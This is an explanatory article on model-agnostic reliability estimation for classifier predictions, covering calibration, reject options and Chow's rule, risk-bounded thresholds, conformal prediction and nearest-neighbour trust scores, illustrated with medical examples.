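# Estimating the reliability of a classifier's predictions from outside the model, and whether the estimator can itself be understood

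## What does it mean to judge one prediction from outside the model?

A classifier is a machine-learning program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a scan "tumour" or "no tumour", or a loan application "will repay" or "will default". Developers train it on past cases whose classes they know. It then returns a class for every new case, even when it is likely to be wrong. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, consider this a drawback in fields such as medical diagnosis, where a wrong answer can do serious harm even if the model is accurate overall. Reliability estimation scores each prediction separately, so that people can act on the reliable ones and check the doubtful ones.

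The *base classifier* is the trained model whose predictions are in question. A *reliability estimator* is any procedure that scores how likely one of those predictions is to be correct, and the *reliability score* is the number it returns. An estimator that works from outside does not use the base classifier's internal computation. Sometimes this is necessary because the company that built the model keeps it closed, and sometimes it is a choice, as when a hospital wants a check that will still work after it replaces the model.

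### The probability that this answer is right

*Reliable Classifications with Machine Learning* (Kukar and Kononenko, 2002) defines the reliability of a single classification as the estimated probability that it is correct. For a classifier h, a case x and its true class Y, this is Pr(h(x) = Y | X = x), the chance that the predicted class is the true class, given what the record contains about the case. *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Rios and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example in which a classifier puts a patient's probability of having a tumour at 0.89. That exceeds the cut-off of 0.5, so the prediction is "positive", and a separate procedure then assigns it a reliability of 0.7. Taken at face value, both numbers estimate the chance that this patient has a tumour. They can differ because the estimator uses evidence that the classifier's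 output leaves out, such as how often the classifier was right about similar patients.

The patient either has a tumour or does not, so nobody can check the 0.7 against this one patient. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) explain in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that data supply averages over groups, called reference classes, and that one person belongs to many groups. The death rate among women of Alice's age will generally differ from the rate among women of her age with her blood pressure, and a group that matches everything known about Alice is too small to estimate a rate from. They also describe two worlds that nobody could tell apart from a record of outcomes. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's chance is 0 or 1.

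How much this matters is disputed. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that calibrating a score within groups cannot settle what the score means for each member. One would already have to know which groups are the right ones, and anyone with a general way of finding them could look up the group's frequency and skip the calibration. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there is a real problem, since one can choose a prediction method that promises calibration on the sets one cares about. The practical consequence for reliability estimation is modest: a score of 0.7 needs a named group of cases to which it applies. *Local Calibration* (Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2021) builds the group into the measurement by averaging, for each prediction,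 the reliability of similar predictions. Similarity depends on both the features of the cases and the classifier's stated confidence.

### Accuracy, calibration, uncertainty and robustness

Average accuracy describes a classifier's performance on a collection of cases. A classifier with 90% accuracy may be right on 98% of the routine cases that make up five-sixths of its work, but on only half of the rest. Calibration is also a property of many predictions together. Among predictions with a stated probability of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. A classifier could be calibrated by stating its average accuracy as the probability for every prediction, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which predictions to check.

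The word "reliability" adds to the difficulty because it has several meanings. Weather forecasters use it to mean calibration, as Nicora and colleagues note. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, takes the term from an engineering standard, where it means a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, over a given time. That definition applies to the system as a whole, so it can't be used to rate the prediction for a single patient.

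Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, treat uncertainty and robustness as different kinds of evidence about the reliability of a single prediction. An uncertainty measure estimates how much uncertainty there is, for example from how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. Their robustness measure is how much uncertainty there could be before the predicted class changed. It is calculated by starting from the probability distribution that the classifier has learned and expanding a neighbourhood of distributions around it until one of them gives a different class. The larger the neighbourhood at that point, the more robust the prediction. On benchmark datasets, they found that robustness could identify errors better than uncertainty, and that a combination of the two could do better still. Neither measure gives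 the probability that a prediction is right, and a prediction can be wrong even when it is both certain and robust.

### What an estimator has to work with

At minimum, an estimator receives only the class label. *Label Forensics* (2025) studies this setting for text classifiers, where an investigator submits sentences and gets back a label for each, with no probabilities and no access to the parameters. Many classifiers also return a score for every class, which shows whether "tumour" won narrowly or by a wide margin. With deeper access, an estimator can also use the classifier's weights, its activations (intermediate values that a neural network computes on the way to its output) and its gradients (how the output would shift under small changes).

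Access to labelled data is separate from access to the model. A hospital may have records of thousands of past patients with confirmed diagnoses but see only the labels the model predicts. It also matters whether the model was trained on those patients, because a classifier usually does better on its training cases than on new ones.

Papers name these levels inconsistently. *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (2018) calls an estimator black-box if it receives only the full list of class probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies log-probabilities as grey-box access, along with activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how developers built and deployed the system. Listing what the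 estimator receives is therefore safer than calling its access black-box or grey-box.

A *model-agnostic* estimator works with any kind of base classifier because it needs only inputs, outputs and labelled data, not the classifier's internals. Outputs include both labels and class scores, though an estimator that depends on scores cannot be used with a classifier that returns only labels. A *post-hoc* estimator is added after training and leaves the base classifier unchanged. It may read the classifier's internals, but then it is not model-agnostic.

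Kukar and Kononenko's method is a borderline case of judging a prediction from outside the model. It adds the new case, with its predicted class, to the training data, trains a second classifier and compares the two classifiers' probabilities for that case. A large change suggests that the prediction is unreliable. The method works with any learning algorithm that outputs class probabilities, and it does not alter the original classifier. But the user needs the training data and the training procedure, and must rerun that procedure for every case, which no closed commercial service would permit.

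### Ambiguity and novelty

Training cases can be drawn as red and blue dots on graph paper, with two measurements fixing each dot's position. Most red dots lie on the left and most blue dots on the right, with a strip down the middle where the colours mix. The base classifier is a straight line through that strip, with red predicted to its left and blue to its right. A new case that lands in the strip gets a colour, although its neighbours are half red and half blue. This is *ambiguity*, which means the model cannot separate the classes in this region. Another case lands in a far corner where there are no dots. The line extends there too, so this case gets a colour with no past case to support it. This is *novelty*, which means the input is unlike the training data.

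Hendrickx and colleagues explain that ambiguity has more than one cause. The classes may overlap, perhaps because nobody recorded the measurement that would separate them, or the true boundary may be a curve while the classifier can only draw straight lines. More data of the same kind solves neither problem. Novelty can come from gaps in the training set, a broken sensor, changes in the world since training, or an input that somebody designed to mislead.

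A classifier can do well on its test set and still be unreliable on novel or ambiguous cases. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) gives a two-measurement example, much like the sheet of dots, in which the classifier scores above 90% on its test set but gets one of the new query points wrong. Two standard techniques, prediction intervals and conformal prediction, failed to mark that point as untrustworthy. An estimator needs different evidence to detect novelty and ambiguity. Nicora and colleagues check for novelty by testing whether the case resembles the training data, then check for ambiguity by measuring how well the classifier did on the most similar cases.

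### A thousand cases

Suppose a base classifier makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. An estimator scores all 1,000 predictions, and its users set aside the 200 with the lowest scores. Those 200 contain 70 of the errors.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Set aside | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

*Coverage* is the share of cases on which the users keep the prediction, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the kept predictions, here 30 out of 800, or 3.75%, down from 10%. Setting aside 200 predictions at random would remove about 20 errors and leave about 80 among the other 800, which is still 10%, so the whole gain comes from the estimator's ability to rank predictions. However, somebody must now check 130 correct predictions that need no correction.

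*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures such results against an ideal ranking that puts every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. If a classifier is 90% accurate, the ideal ranking leaves no errors at any coverage up to 90%. The estimator in the table falls 3.75 percentage points short of this ideal at 80% coverage. The ideal is often unattainable, because where the classes truly overlap, nobody can know in advance which predictions will be wrong.

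Coverage and selective risk describe one cut-off, while *AUROC* for error detection describes the whole ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a lower reliability score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table is only enough to narrow the AUROC to a range. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction. In 70 × 770 = 53,900 of them, the wrong prediction was set aside and the correct one kept, which is the right order. In 30 × 130 = 3,900, the order is reversed. The other 32,200 pairs lie on the same side of the cut-off, and their order depends on the exact scores. The AUROC could therefore be anything from about 0.60 to 0.96, and counting each of these 32,200 pairs as half gives 0.78. Two estimators with the same results at 80% coverage may differ widely at 95%.

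Better accuracy does not guarantee a better ranking of predictions by reliability. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 image classifiers, using each one's own confidence as the score. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but no confidence cut-off could raise its accuracy above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% whenever the cut-off kept fewer than half of its predictions.

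### Why the classifier's own confidence may mislead

The obvious reliability score is the probability that many classifiers already attach to the predicted class. It takes no extra work to obtain, and Rabanser and Papernot cite a large comparison in which it was often hard to beat. Its weakness is that it comes from the same fitted function as the prediction. On the sheet of dots, confidence grows with distance from the line. If the line is in the wrong place, the confidence is wrong too. The strange case in the far corner gets a probability close to 1 because it is a long way from the line. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) write in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* that "a classifier may simply not be the best judge of its own trustworthiness." Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted images and on cancer slides from a different hospital, and found that confidence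 became worse at isolating the easy cases as conditions changed more.

Recalibration makes a model's confidence match its accuracy, but it need not help separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Galil and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every prediction. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't indicate which 5% will fail. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but assigns 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, because its predictions at 0.6 are always right, but its AUROC is 1, and an investor could avoid losses by acting only on those predictions.

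Most simple recalibration methods are monotonic, meaning they change the scores without reversing the order of any two. If a wrong prediction scores 0.95 and a correct one scores 0.80, recalibration may change these to 0.75 and 0.65. The new scores could be more accurate, but the wrong prediction still ranks above the correct one. At any given coverage, users therefore keep the same predictions as before, with the same errors. Methods that sort scores into a few bins can even make the ranking worse, because predictions in the same bin become tied and their order is lost.

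Temperature scaling is a partial exception. It divides the raw class scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities, and with three or more classes this can change how cases rank. Suppose one prediction has a probability of 0.65, with seven other classes at 0.05 each, and another has 0.60, with a single other class at 0.40. A temperature of 2 lowers them to about 0.34 and 0.55, which reverses their order. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved AUROC considerably in most cases, but in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments it left the shortfall from the ideal ranking largely unchanged. Even where it helps, it uses only the scores that the classifier has already produced, so it can't separate a correct prediction from a wrong one with identical class scores. That requires further information about the two cases.

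### Three senses of "transparent"

A doctor who receives a reliability score may want to understand it in any of three senses. They may want to know its meaning, for example that nine in ten of the predictions scored 0.9 are correct. They may want to follow the mechanism, which is the computation that leads from the case to the number. Or they may want the reason this patient's prediction scored low. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates mechanism from reason by noting that people explain their decisions without exposing how their brains work. NIST uses "explainability" for the mechanism and "interpretability" for both the meaning of an output and the reason for it. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) argues that reasons in particular are needed, because people cannot understand a model's limits without an account of why some inputs are harder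 for it than others.

In a lung-cancer example from *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026), the estimator gives a reason to doubt a prediction, but not a probability of error or a method a doctor could follow. The classifier wrongly returned "positive" for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. The estimator gave the prediction an uncertainty of 0.916 and attributed 0.48 of it, by far the largest share shown, to the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist could use that at once, because a yes-or-no entry is too coarse and they would need to know how much the man smokes. The 0.916 is a weighted sum of errors, not a 91.6% chance that the prediction is wrong. To compute it, the method takes the classifier's compressed internal representation of the patient, uses another neural network to rebuild the patient's data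 from it, and adds up the rebuilding errors, giving more weight to the features that matter most to the prediction. No doctor could follow those networks by hand. The method also needs access to the classifier's internals, so it is not model-agnostic.

The trust score of Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, is easy to understand but does not give the probability that a prediction is correct. It divides the distance from the new case to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class, so a score of 3 means that the nearest rival class is three times as far away as the predicted class. Someone would still have to count how often predictions with that score are correct. A neural network trained to predict the classifier's errors, then calibrated on new cases, could supply that frequency, but the doctor could not trace its computation or tell why this patient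 got 0.6.

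## When should a classifier decline to answer?

The usual way to act on a low reliability score is a *reject option*, a rule that withholds the prediction and leaves the case to a person, a further test or a slower model. In the example of 1,000 cases, setting aside the 200 lowest-scoring predictions cut the error rate from 10% to 3.75%. The right number to set aside depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

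### Chow's rule

Suppose that a correct prediction has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of c, whether or not the prediction was right. Let e be the probability that the base classifier is wrong about a particular case. Keeping the prediction has an expected loss of e and rejecting it has a loss of c, so rejecting is better when e > c and keeping is better when e < c. Deciding each case this way also minimizes the expected total loss, because the total is the sum over all cases. This is Chow's rule, which Chow published in 1970. It applies to any fixed classifier, good or bad, because each decision depends only on whether the classifier's chance of being wrong about that case exceeds c.

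Suppose a wrong result costs €500 to correct and a manual check costs €100, so c = 0.2. The classifier should keep a prediction with a 12% chance of error, because 0.12 is less than 0.2, and send one with a 30% chance of error to be checked. Each check at that 30% level saves €50 on average, or 0.1 of the cost of an error, even though seven out of ten will find nothing wrong.

The same arithmetic works for groups of predictions. Suppose the 200 predictions set aside earlier consist of 100 with very low scores and 100 with middling ones:

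| Reliability score | Predictions | Errors | Error rate | Cost if kept | Cost if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 30 | 3.75% | 30 | 160 |
| Middling | 100 | 15 | 15% | 15 | 20 |
| Very low | 100 | 55 | 55% | 55 | 20 |

The total loss is 100 if we keep everything, 70 if we reject all 200, and 65 if we reject only the 100 lowest. The 200 together have an error rate of 35%, well above c, but rejecting them all is still a mistake because the middling group is wrong less than 20% of the time.

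When some errors are worse than others, the decision to reject a prediction should depend on its expected loss instead of its probability of error. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed tumour and 0.2 for a rejection. A prediction of "no tumour" with a 3% chance of error has an expected loss of 0.3, which is more than the loss for a rejection, so a doctor should check it. A prediction of "tumour" with a 15% chance of error has an expected loss of only 0.15, so the classifier can return it.

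It is often hard to choose a value for c, the loss assigned to a rejection. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, where it is hard to quantify the loss from handing control back to the driver. Users can instead set a target for selective risk and keep as many predictions as it allows, or set a target for coverage and minimize the error rate. A coverage target suits a laboratory whose staff can check at most 200 slides a day. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that, for a fixed classifier, all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule, which keeps a prediction if its expected loss is below a threshold and rejects it if the loss is above. The rules differ only in the threshold and in how they treat cases exactly on it, which may be decided at random.

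A target risk is an average over all accepted predictions, so the threshold for accepting a single prediction can be higher than the target. With a target of 5%, the users in the table can keep both the high and the middling groups, which together have 45 errors in 900 predictions. Predictions in the middling group have a 15% chance of error, but the high group's lower error rate brings the average down to 5%.

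### Why a good ranking can be enough

Chow's rule compares c with the true probability of error, which is unknown. If c = 0.2 and a classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to a group of predictions, the estimated chance of error is 0.1 and the rule accepts them all. But if only 75% of them are correct, the actual chance of error is 0.25 and the rule should have rejected them. Hendrickx and colleagues consider Chow's rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data, as nearly all are in practice.

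A score does not have to be a probability if labelled data are available to set the threshold. Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score *proper* if cases with a lower expected loss always get a lower score. With the right threshold, any proper score gives the same best rule as the true probabilities. The trust score of Jiang and colleagues, for example, is a ratio of two distances. Suppose that on labelled cases kept out of training, predictions with a ratio just above 1.4 are wrong 18% of the time and those just below it 22% of the time. A cut-off at 1.4 then implements c = 0.2, although 1.4 is not a probability. A coverage target does not require labels. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the standard method of setting the cut-off at a percentile of the scores on held-out cases. To keep 80% of predictions, users choose the 20th percentile.

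However, the scores have to rank cases correctly across all groups, not only within each group. If a score of 0.8 goes with a 10% error rate for adults and a 30% error rate for children, a single cut-off at 0.8 will be too strict for one group or too lax for the other. Separate thresholds can correct this, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that they take more data and computation to set.

Researchers rarely test both the ranking and the numerical accuracy of a score. According to *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), calibration studies usually leave out the trade-off between risk and coverage, while selective prediction studies do not test whether the confidences are numerically accurate. A score that has passed only a ranking test is good enough for sorting predictions into "keep" and "check", but showing the number to a patient also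 requires testing its numerical accuracy.

### When the expert also makes mistakes

A constant c assigns the same penalty to every rejection. In practice, a rejected case usually goes to somebody who may also get it wrong, and who may be better at some cases than at others. *Learning to defer* takes this into account. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) describes the ordinary reject option as the special case of learning to defer in which every deferral has the same penalty.

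Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the corresponding version of Chow's rule for a classifier that has already been trained. The classifier should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of consulting the expert. Suppose the loss is measured by the chance of error and the cost is 0.1. If the classifier has a 30% chance of error on one scan and the radiologist has 25%, the gap is only 0.05, so the classifier should answer. If the chances on another scan are 25% and 5%, the gap is 0.2, so the radiologist should take over. The classifier therefore keeps the scan on which it is less reliable, because the radiologist would hardly do better. A threshold on the classifier's confidence that separated the two scans would defer the first and keep the second, which is why such thresholds can fail when experts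 are specialised.

Soen and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate scorer to compare it with the expert. Their method was competitive with existing methods, held up better across different kinds of corrupted data, and let users change the rate of deferral without retraining. Its drawback as an outside estimator is that it needs extra data. A hospital, for example, needs to know how well its radiologists do on various kinds of case, as well as how well the classifier does.

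### Where the rejecting part sits

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish three designs by how the *rejector*, the part that rejects, is connected to the base classifier when a new case arrives. A *separated* rejector receives nothing from the classifier. It filters the cases first, and the classifier processes only those that get through. A typical one draws a boundary around the training data and rejects whatever falls outside.

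A *dependent* rejector runs after the classifier and uses its output or its internal properties. The most common kind compares the classifier's confidence with a threshold. Another makes small changes to the input, such as rotating an image slightly, and checks whether the predicted class changes. This check needs only the predicted class, so it would work even with a closed commercial service that returned nothing else.

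An *integrated* rejector is part of the classifier, which has "reject" as one more possible output. In one neural-network design, a shared network feeds one layer that predicts and another that rejects. Joint training can improve both, because the model does not have to fit training cases it will reject.

Developers can add a separated or dependent rejector to a finished model, but an integrated rejector requires a new model and often a new training algorithm. Some dependent rejectors work with only one type of classifier. For example, a rejector that uses the distance to the boundary of a support vector machine, which separates classes with a flat surface, works only with support vector machines. If developers can't inspect or retrain a classifier, they can use only separated rejectors and dependent rejectors that need nothing beyond its outputs.

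Hendrickx and colleagues write that one benefit of separating the filter from the classifier is that it makes it "transparent why a prediction was or was not made". This is true in a limited sense. A separated filter receives only the input, so the cause of a rejection must lie there, but whether a doctor can find it depends on the filter. "The patient is 12, and the training patients were between 40 and 85" gives the doctor a reason, but an outlier score calculated from 300 measurements does not, even though the filter is just as separate.

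The same survey also notes that developers typically use separated rejectors only to detect novelty. On the sheet of red and blue dots, such a filter would stop the case in the far corner but let through one in the mixed strip, where there are plenty of training dots. The clear reason is therefore available for only one kind of likely error, and the ambiguous cases reach the classifier without a warning. A separated rejector could in principle detect the mixture of colours from the labelled dots alone, but it would need the classifier's answers, at least during training, to detect that the classifier had drawn its line in the wrong place.

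Hendrickx and colleagues mention one exception, by Asif and Minhas, who trained a classifier and a rejector together and penalised both wrong predictions and wrong rejections. The rejector then runs on its own and recognises inputs similar to those the classifier got wrong. Punzi and colleagues note that it can also reject ambiguous cases. Because the rejector is a neural network, though, a user can tell which component rejected a case but not why. A simple filter makes a rejection understandable, but simple filters that run separately from the classifier mostly catch novel inputs.

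Combining two rejectors, one for novelty and one for ambiguity, covers both kinds of error, but the recorded reason for a rejection may be incomplete. If a case is both novel and ambiguous, a system that checks novelty first and stops at the first failed check will record only "novel". The case is rejected either way, but the missing reason may matter to a doctor deciding what to do next, since a repeat scan could solve one problem and not the other.

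### A threshold with a bound on the risk

When a threshold is chosen on held-out data, the error rate there may have been low by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, accounts for this without access to the classifier's internals. It takes a labelled sample that was not used in training, a reliability score, a target for selective risk and a small probability δ of missing that target. It requires no assumptions about the score, which could be the classifier's own confidence, a distance to past cases or the output of a second model trained to predict errors.

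The procedure first sorts the held-out cases by score. For a candidate threshold, it counts the n predictions kept and the k errors among them, then works out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. The bound b is the error rate at which a sample of n would contain k or fewer errors with probability only δ:

Σ (n choose j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k.

When there are no errors, this reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ. If a threshold keeps 100 predictions and all of them are correct, the bound b is about 3% at δ = 0.05.

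Suppose the 1,000 cases in the table are the held-out sample. The threshold that keeps 800 predictions has 30 errors, an observed rate of 3.75%, and the bound at δ = 0.05 is about 5%. But the procedure tries several thresholds, and each try adds a chance of being misled by luck. It searches by repeated halving, which takes ten steps for 1,000 cases, so it uses δ/10 = 0.005 at each step. This raises the bound to about 5.8%. For the threshold that keeps 900 predictions with 45 errors, the bound is about 7.2%. If the target is 6%, keeping 800 is acceptable but keeping 900 is not, even though the observed rate among the 900 was only 5%. The search would settle somewhere between the two. Requiring more certainty reduces coverage, but the reduction would be smaller with a larger sample.

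Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the procedure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right about 93.5% of the time. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it, with δ = 0.001. For a target error rate of 1%, the procedure kept 78.6% of the test images, and 0.92% of those predictions were wrong. For a target of 2%, it kept 84.7% of the images, and 1.49% of those predictions were wrong.

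The remaining coverage depends on how the score ranks predictions. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same type of network at 60% coverage. About 10% of the kept predictions were wrong when they used the highest class probability as the score, compared with more than 20% when they used a score based on how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network. The bound is valid even for a useless score, but there may then be no threshold that meets the target.

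Other procedures give different guarantees. *Learn then Test* (2021) also uses exact binomial calculations, and its guarantee holds with high probability over the choice of held-out sample. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyses the simplest method, which takes the lowest threshold whose error rate on the held-out data meets the target. This method is hard to analyse because raising the threshold can increase the error rate. For example, if one of ten kept predictions is wrong and raising the threshold removes one correct prediction, the error rate goes from 10% to 11.1%. Angelopoulos proves that the simple method still meets the target on average, up to a margin that is small when the score ranks cases well. In a test with 1,000 ImageNet images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated margin was 0.6 percentage points, and the simple method's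 accuracy was very slightly below 90%. Learn then Test was much more conservative and kept fewer predictions.

An average guarantee allows some held-out samples to produce a bad threshold as long as others make up for it. A hospital that draws one sample and uses the resulting threshold for years has more reason to want a high-probability guarantee. It should also fix its target risk beforehand. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that the classic results, including Geifman and El-Yaniv's, control the risk for a single target chosen in advance. They don't account for the role of chance when the hospital tries several targets and keeps the one with the most attractive coverage.

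### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of classes instead of one, with more classes when the classifier is less certain. The set contains the true class with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, which needs a trained classifier and a fresh labelled sample called the calibration set.

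A classifier labels photographs of skin as "mole", "melanoma" or "wart" and returns a probability for each label. Nine calibration patients have confirmed diagnoses, and a clinic wants the predicted set of labels to contain the true diagnosis 80% of the time.

1. For each calibration patient, look up the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis. Let the nine values be 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.65, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10.
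2. Subtract each from 1 to get a score for how badly the classifier did: 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90.
3. Multiply the number of patients plus one by the desired probability, rounding up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so take the eighth-smallest score, 0.65.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose own score is at most 0.65, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.35.

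If a set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.35, a patient with probabilities of 0.80 for a mole, 0.15 for melanoma and 0.05 for a wart gets the set {mole}. A patient with probabilities of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10 gets {mole, melanoma}, and one with 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 gets an empty set.

The guarantee holds because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, the score for their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order, ignoring ties. The set misses the true diagnosis only if that score comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10. This is true however the classifier works, even if its probabilities are inaccurate. Papers on the subject call the share of sets that contain the true class "coverage", but "hit rate" avoids confusion with the share of predictions kept.

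A reasonable way to turn this into a reject option is to keep a prediction when the set contains exactly one class and withhold it otherwise, but the hit rate does not carry over to the predictions that are kept. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 patients get two-class sets that always contain the truth, and the other 500 get single-class sets that are right 400 times. The hit rate is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, but only 80% of the predictions the clinic acts on are correct. To guarantee the accuracy of those predictions, the clinic needs a bound on selective risk, which is the error rate among the predictions it keeps.

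### What the guarantees leave open

Both kinds of guarantee are averages over cases, so they can hide a high error rate in a small group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B, where the sets always contain the truth for A and never for B. The sets meet the 90% guarantee but are useless for everyone in group B. For selective risk, if 40 of the 800 kept predictions in the table are for children, those predictions could account for 16 of the 30 errors, an error rate of 40%.

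When the groups are known and each has enough labelled cases, the remedy is to calibrate within each group. This does not work for individual cases. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) cites a proof that no method can guarantee the hit rate at every input without further assumptions, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a new proof that no non-trivial guarantee of this kind is possible. As with Alice's death rate, too few past cases match the new one exactly, so any estimate has to assume that similar cases behave similarly.

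The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration cases and a promised hit rate of 90%, Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that the actual rate will typically be between 88% and 92%. They consider 1,000 cases enough for most purposes, but nine patients would be far too few for a real clinic.

A more serious condition is that future cases must resemble the calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a system for MRI scans that is calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, then used in a hospital where 5% of patients are infants, so the guarantee no longer holds. If the link between scans and diseases is unchanged and the new proportions are known, weighting can restore the guarantee by counting each infant in the calibration set 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 times and each adult 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 times. If cases change gradually, users can give recent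 ones more weight, but the remaining error then depends on how much the cases have changed, which users can only guess.

Neither correction helps with a truly novel case, such as a scan from a broken machine, because the calibration data contain no similar cases to weight more heavily. A novelty filter can have a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Users score how unusual each calibration case is and set the cut-off so that, on average, at most, say, 5% of ordinary new cases exceed it. The guarantee does not cover how many novel cases the filter will catch, since that depends on whether the score responds to the kind of novelty that occurs.

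All of these procedures use the score only to rank cases or compare them with a cut-off, so it doesn't matter where the score comes from. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) explains that the average guarantee holds even when the underlying model is bad, though the result is less useful. A score that a doctor can work out on paper and one from a network with millions of weights will get the same bound if they rank the held-out cases in the same order. The bound means that, with 95% confidence, no more than 6% of the predictions kept at that cut-off are wrong. It doesn't show the doctor how the score was produced, and the only reason it gives for withholding a patient's prediction is that the score was too low. To find out why the score was low, the doctor needs either an estimator simple enough to read or a separate explanation of a more complex one.

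## What do similar past cases say about a prediction?

One of the simplest reliability estimators looks up past cases that resemble the new one and checks how the classifier did on them. If the classifier was wrong about four of the ten most similar patients, a doctor has reason to doubt its answer about this patient and can open those four records to see what went wrong.

### Density and local fit

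*Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019) recommends two checks on each new case. Under the *density principle*, a prediction is reliable only if the case is close to the training data. Under the *local fit principle*, it is reliable only if the classifier was accurate on the training cases nearest to it. *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (Schulam and Saria, 2019) traces both ideas to a 1992 paper by Leonard and colleagues.

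On the sheet of red and blue dots, the density check catches the case in the far corner and the local fit check catches the one in the mixed strip. The local fit check also catches cases where the classifier has drawn its line in the wrong place, because it uses the classifier's own answers. Neither check can replace the other. The classifier may have been right about all the nearest neighbours of the case in the far corner, but they are too far away to be much evidence about that case.

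Local fit depends on how many neighbours we count. Suppose the classifier was right about 7 of the 10 nearest cases. If its true accuracy in that region were 80%, it would still get 7 or fewer right about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence of a problem. Counting 100 neighbours reduces the effect of chance, but the hundredth may not be very similar to the case being predicted. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) uses only three neighbours, but flags a forecast only if the average error on those three is at least twice the 90th percentile of all training errors.

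The neighbours should preferably be cases the classifier did not train on. A classifier that has memorised its training cases is right about all of them, so its record would look perfect even in the mixed strip.

### The trust score

The trust score of Jiang and colleagues uses the classes of past cases but not the classifier's record on them. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each class, measure how far each training case is from its tenth-nearest neighbour in the same class. Drop a chosen share of the cases with the largest distances, which leaves the dense core of the class.
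2. Measure the distance from the new case to the core of the predicted class.
3. Measure the distance from the new case to the nearest core of any other class.
4. Divide the second distance by the first.

Suppose the classifier predicts "red" for a new dot that is 1 cm from the blue core and 2 cm from the red core. The score is 1/2 = 0.5. A score below 1 is a warning because it means the nearest core case belongs to a different class from the one the classifier predicted. For another dot, 3 cm from the blue core and 0.5 cm from the red core, the score is 3/0.5 = 6.

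The first step protects the score from stray and mislabelled cases. If a red dot 0.1 cm from the second new dot were mislabelled as blue, the score without filtering would be 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 instead of 6. The filter would probably remove the mislabelled dot because it is far from the other blue dots.

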